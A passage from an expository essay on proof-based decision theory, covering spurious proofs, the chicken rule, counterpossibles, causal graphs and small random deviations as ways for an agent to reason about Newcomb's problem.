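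A third reply described a setting in which the problem does look fair. The agent and the predictor face a long series of such problems, both know what happened in the earlier ones, and the predictor uses logical induction. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy from experience, whatever source code produced it, so only the policy would affect the payoff. Elsewhere, a critic of this approach asked about an agent that expects no more such problems. That agent has no future payoffs to protect, so it tends to take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this.

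Slepnev calls a problem fair if the payoff depends only on the action. Of the two cases with ZFC and PA, the first is fair to programs that halt without an oracle, because the predictor searches PA without a limit and correctly predicts every one of them. Any such program gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The second case is unfair, because two programs that take the same action can receive different payoffs. The program "return 1" gets the million because ZFC has a short proof of what it returns, but a program that returns 1 only after a long calculation, with no short proof of the result, gets nothing.

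The predictor would be wrong about some one-boxers, but it is right about this agent, which takes both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. So that unfairness is not why the agent misses out on the million.

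## Whether logical implication is the wrong measure of what would happen

The remedies so far all evaluate an action using sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u, and try to control which of these sentences the agent acts on. Critics say that spurious proofs arise because designers use the "if ... then" of logic in place of a statement about what would happen, such as "if the agent took both boxes, it would get $1,000", and that the remedies don't address this cause.

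A logical implication can be true even when the corresponding claim about what would happen is false. The agent that uses PA and the chicken rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem. By any ordinary standard, it would not get a billion dollars if it took both boxes. But the sentence A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000 is true, because its "if" clause is false. ZFC can prove this sentence, and the chicken rule ensures only that PA cannot.

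Soares and Fallenstein argue that such an agent has to evaluate a counterpossible, a conditional about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. A() is a fixed program without input, so if it returns 1, it is logically impossible for it to return 2. Some counterpossibles still make intuitive sense. They give the example of how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This reasoning would still seem good if someone proved that P and NP differ. But in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone gives no basis for ranking one counterpossible above another. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that suited decision theory, and doubted that implication was the right one.

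### Whether impossible suppositions have true and false consequences

Standard theories evaluate "if P were so, Q would be so" by looking at the possible situations closest to the actual one in which P holds. If P is impossible, there are no such situations, so these theories make all such conditionals vacuous, as Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles*. Williamson, in his own paper *Counterpossibles*, defends the orthodox view that they are all true, and attributes the impression that some are false to a fallible heuristic people use to judge conditionals.

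If Williamson is right, replacing logical implication with "would" conditionals does not help. For an agent that takes one box, "two-boxing would pay $1,000" and "two-boxing would pay a billion dollars" would both be true. The agent would still need a way to choose among true conditionals, and provability in a suitable theory is one candidate.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against the orthodox view with examples from computability theory. No algorithm decides which sentences of first-order logic are valid, which programs halt, or which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny holds that if validity were decidable, halting would be too, but denies that arithmetical truth would be. The difference has a mathematical basis, since an oracle for validity would settle every question about halting but not every question of arithmetic. Such examples support the critics' assumption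 that there are facts about counterpossibles for a decision theory to capture. But a designer who wants to know what would follow from A()=2 has no comparable theory to use.

### Why the implications are right in Newcomb's problem

Defenders of proof search can reply that in Newcomb's problem the provable implications agree with the intended conditionals, because the genuine implications hold for any program in place of A(). For the program "return 2", the "if" clause of the sentence about two-boxing is true, and the program does receive $1,000. For a one-boxing agent the same sentence is vacuously true, but it is also an instance of a general law that also holds for programs that do take both boxes.

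A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that an implication might count as "serious" if it can be proved without any knowledge of the agent A(), though this condition is probably not necessary. It isn't necessary, because the predictor might run a differently written copy of the agent, and a proof that the copy agrees with the agent has to use the agent's code.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take a similar position on functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory that tells an agent to choose the output of its decision algorithm that would have the best results. They write that a full specification of functional decision theory will need a theory of logical counterfactuals, but that the classic decision problems can be solved without one.

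The reply is weaker outside the basic problem. When the million also depends on PA's consistency, an agent with the chicken rule may have a non-spurious proof that one-boxing yields $0. That proof uses the agent's code, so its conclusion need not hold for other programs. Neither search order nor the chicken rule answers the critics' objection in this case.

### Making the supposition possible

Some philosophers would avoid counterpossibles altogether. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that "my decision algorithm" can mean either one particular mathematical function, which could not have returned a different output, or whichever algorithm the agent uses, which might have been a different one. On the second reading, "if my algorithm recommended one-boxing" supposes something possible. The predictor would have foreseen the recommendation,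 so one-boxing does better. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist and grants this verdict only for the sake of argument.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes something similar. On its account, a different decision in Newcomb's problem requires a different past self, and therefore a different prediction. It recommends this approach over functional decision theory's assumption that a function returns b when it really returns a. In terms of U(), this proposal and the previous one both compare worlds that contain different agents. Replacing A() with "return 1" gives a payoff of $1,000,000, and replacing it with "return 2" gives $1,000.

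*When to take one box, when to take two* also avoids impossible suppositions, because the chooser may be the predictor's simulation. Two-boxing is better for the real participant whatever the box contains, but one-boxing is better for the simulation. Neither action is better in every case, so the causal theorist's argument for two-boxing no longer applies.

A proof-based agent cannot avoid the problem so easily, because it has its own source code. If T includes that code, supposing that A() returns 2 does not turn A() into a different program. Kocurek accepts that the two readings may coincide for artificial agents that know their code, and that a theory for such agents then needs an account of counterpossibles.

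Kocurek favours treating a counterpossible as a change in what words mean. To suppose that A() returns 2, the agent considers interpretations under which "A()" refers to something that returns 2, and checks what else holds under them. This also helps with an objection in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* that probabilities given an impossible supposition may break the rules of probability. For example, given a contradiction, a sentence and its negation might both have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the supposition can change what the agent means by "not" without changing what the theorist means by it, and that the rules are stated in the theorist's terms.

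Kocurek admits that his theory is incomplete, since which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context. In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is about which reinterpretation is reasonable. If the new meaning of "A()" applies to the predictor's line as well as the agent's, one-boxing yields more. If the predictor runs a copy under another name, someone still has to decide whether the new meaning extends to the copy.

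### Replacing the agent's output by hand

Replacing every call to the agent with a constant avoids spurious proofs, but it leads to two-boxing if the replacement misses the predictor's copy.

Finding every copy of the agent is hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a procedure would recognise a copy that was written in a different programming language or deliberately obfuscated. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same value.

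Equal output would also be the wrong test. Suppose the predictor's program is just "return 1", so the box is always full and the agent should take both boxes. If the agent takes one box, its output matches the predictor's by coincidence. A procedure that evaluated two-boxing by replacing every program with the same output as the agent would then change the prediction too. Two-boxing would appear to pay only $1,000, and the agent's mistake of taking one box would look correct.

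Provable equality works better for an agent with the chicken rule. PA proves that the agent returns the same value as an exact copy of itself, but cannot prove that it returns the same value as the program "return 1", because that would prove what the agent chooses. The search for proofs can therefore distinguish a copy of the agent from a program that only happens to return the same value, which is an advantage over replacement by hand. The advantage disappears if the theory is strong enough to prove what the agent does.

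### Changing a node in a graph

A causal model describes each variable by an equation that gives its causes. To calculate what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one deletes its equation and puts the value into all the others, as Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The answer in Newcomb's problem depends on which variable one changes. Let N be the output of the agent's algorithm, F the forecast and C the choice:

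- F := N
- C := N
- U := (1,000,000 if F=1, otherwise 0) + (1,000 if C=2, otherwise 0)

Causal decision theory calculates the effect of changing C, which does not affect F, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Changing N changes both F and C, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein present this second calculation as a first attempt to formalise updateless decision theory.

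The method gives the right answer once someone has drawn the arrow from N to F, but there is no general procedure for drawing it. Detecting exact copies of the agent would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. To represent the corresponding predictor in Newcomb's problem, the graph needs an arrow from N and another from a source of random error. With both arrows, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Without the arrow from N, two-boxing again has the higher expected payoff.

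The graph is even harder to draw when the predictor has only an imperfect model of the agent and runs no copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein say it is unclear how a change in one logical fact should affect another. They turned to proof search partly because searching for proofs about U() can find the agent's copies and trace their effects without anyone having to mark them in advance. The graph can replace implication only if its designer already knows where those copies are and what they affect.

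### Conditioning on the action

An agent can know its source code without knowing what the code returns. It could assign a probability to A()=1 and calculate its expected payoff given each action. If both actions have positive probability and the agent is sure that the prediction matches its choice, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

This method can succeed where no proof exists. Suppose the predictor runs B(), and the agent cannot prove that B() agrees with A() but assigns a 90% probability to agreement whichever action it takes. It then expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing. A proof-based agent in the same position would fall back on its default.

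The calculation still breaks down if the agent is certain that it will not take one box. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concerns agents that model themselves as part of their environment. It rules out such certainty by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives every action a positive probability after every history.

A positive probability keeps the calculation defined, but the result may still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, the agent concludes that its hardware is damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent would take one box only if a cosmic ray disturbed it after the prediction. The predictor has forecast two-boxing, so the opaque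 box is empty even if the agent takes one box. Conditioning on each action then makes two-boxing look better, although an agent whose algorithm took one box would get the million.

### Small random deviations

Random deviations can cause the same error as the cosmic ray. The reader of Slepnev's 2011 post who proposed independent deviations calculated the probability of finding the million given that the agent takes one box, and found that it tends to 1 as the chance of a deviation shrinks, even if the agent would otherwise take both boxes.

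Slepnev asked whether the event "A()=1" referred to the predictor's call or the agent's actual choice, which exposes the reader's mistake. The reader counted the box as full when only the actual choice deviates, but in that case the predictor's call still returns 2, so the box is empty.

The table gives the expected payoffs for an agent that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a program that picks either action with equal probability, and that otherwise takes both boxes.

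| Type of replacement | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each call | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Both calls together, with separate random picks | $500,000 | About $3,500 |
| Both calls together, with the same random pick | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing can win even if the link between the calls is weak. If deviations are very rare, it wins as long as the prediction also deviates in more than one in a thousand of the cases where the choice does. The threshold is the same for an agent that otherwise takes one box. But some link has to exist, and random noise in the agent's hardware after the prediction does not provide one.

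The reader replied that nobody has to implement the replacements, so a designer may define their probabilities in any convenient way. That would allow joint replacement, if the designer could first pick out the agents in the world program. The reader then noticed that the predictor and the agent might run separate but identical routines, and that the proofs fail unless someone can verify this. Slepnev answered that a good solution should be "crisp" and not depend on the agent's "fuzzy reasoning abilities", because the aim was to define optimisation mathematically.

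### Keeping implication and blocking the bad proof

Another approach keeps implication but replaces the logic that allows Löbian arguments. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds in any such logic that allows self-referential sentences and whose operator obeys three rules corresponding to the three facts about □. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics meet these conditions and are therefore unsound, and proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem.

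This doesn't help an agent that searches for proofs in PA, because the three facts are true of provability in PA and a designer cannot drop them. A two-box-seeking agent that acted on beliefs instead might take one box by default, because without Löb's theorem nothing would force it to believe that two-boxing pays more. But if it did come to believe this, it would take both boxes and make the belief true.

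A proof-theoretic proposal from 2023 defends implication directly. Its agent works out what follows if the world it is already in is one where it takes a given action, rather than imagining a different world. To stop spurious proofs, the proposal borrows an idea from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who compared the length of a proof of a sentence with the length of a proof of its negation. The result is the chicken rule, as the proposal's author later acknowledged, applied to any refutation of an action that the agent finds before it finds a payoff for that action. So if PA is consistent, any refutation of an action has more steps than the shortest proof of a payoff for it. The agent needs no oracle and no random deviations.

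In Newcomb's problem, the rule protects the agent from any spurious proof that first refutes one-boxing and then derives a payoff, but it does not exclude a short proof of the wrong payoff that contains no refutation. If the agent's theory again includes the extra axioms that one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000, these payoffs have one-line proofs that are shorter than any refutation, and the agent takes both boxes.

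The author suggests checking for somewhat longer refutations, for example up to n + 100 steps. This works if the check is long enough to find the refutation that combines the false payoff with the genuine one. Slepnev's 2012 agent already has a much wider margin, because it checks all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ.
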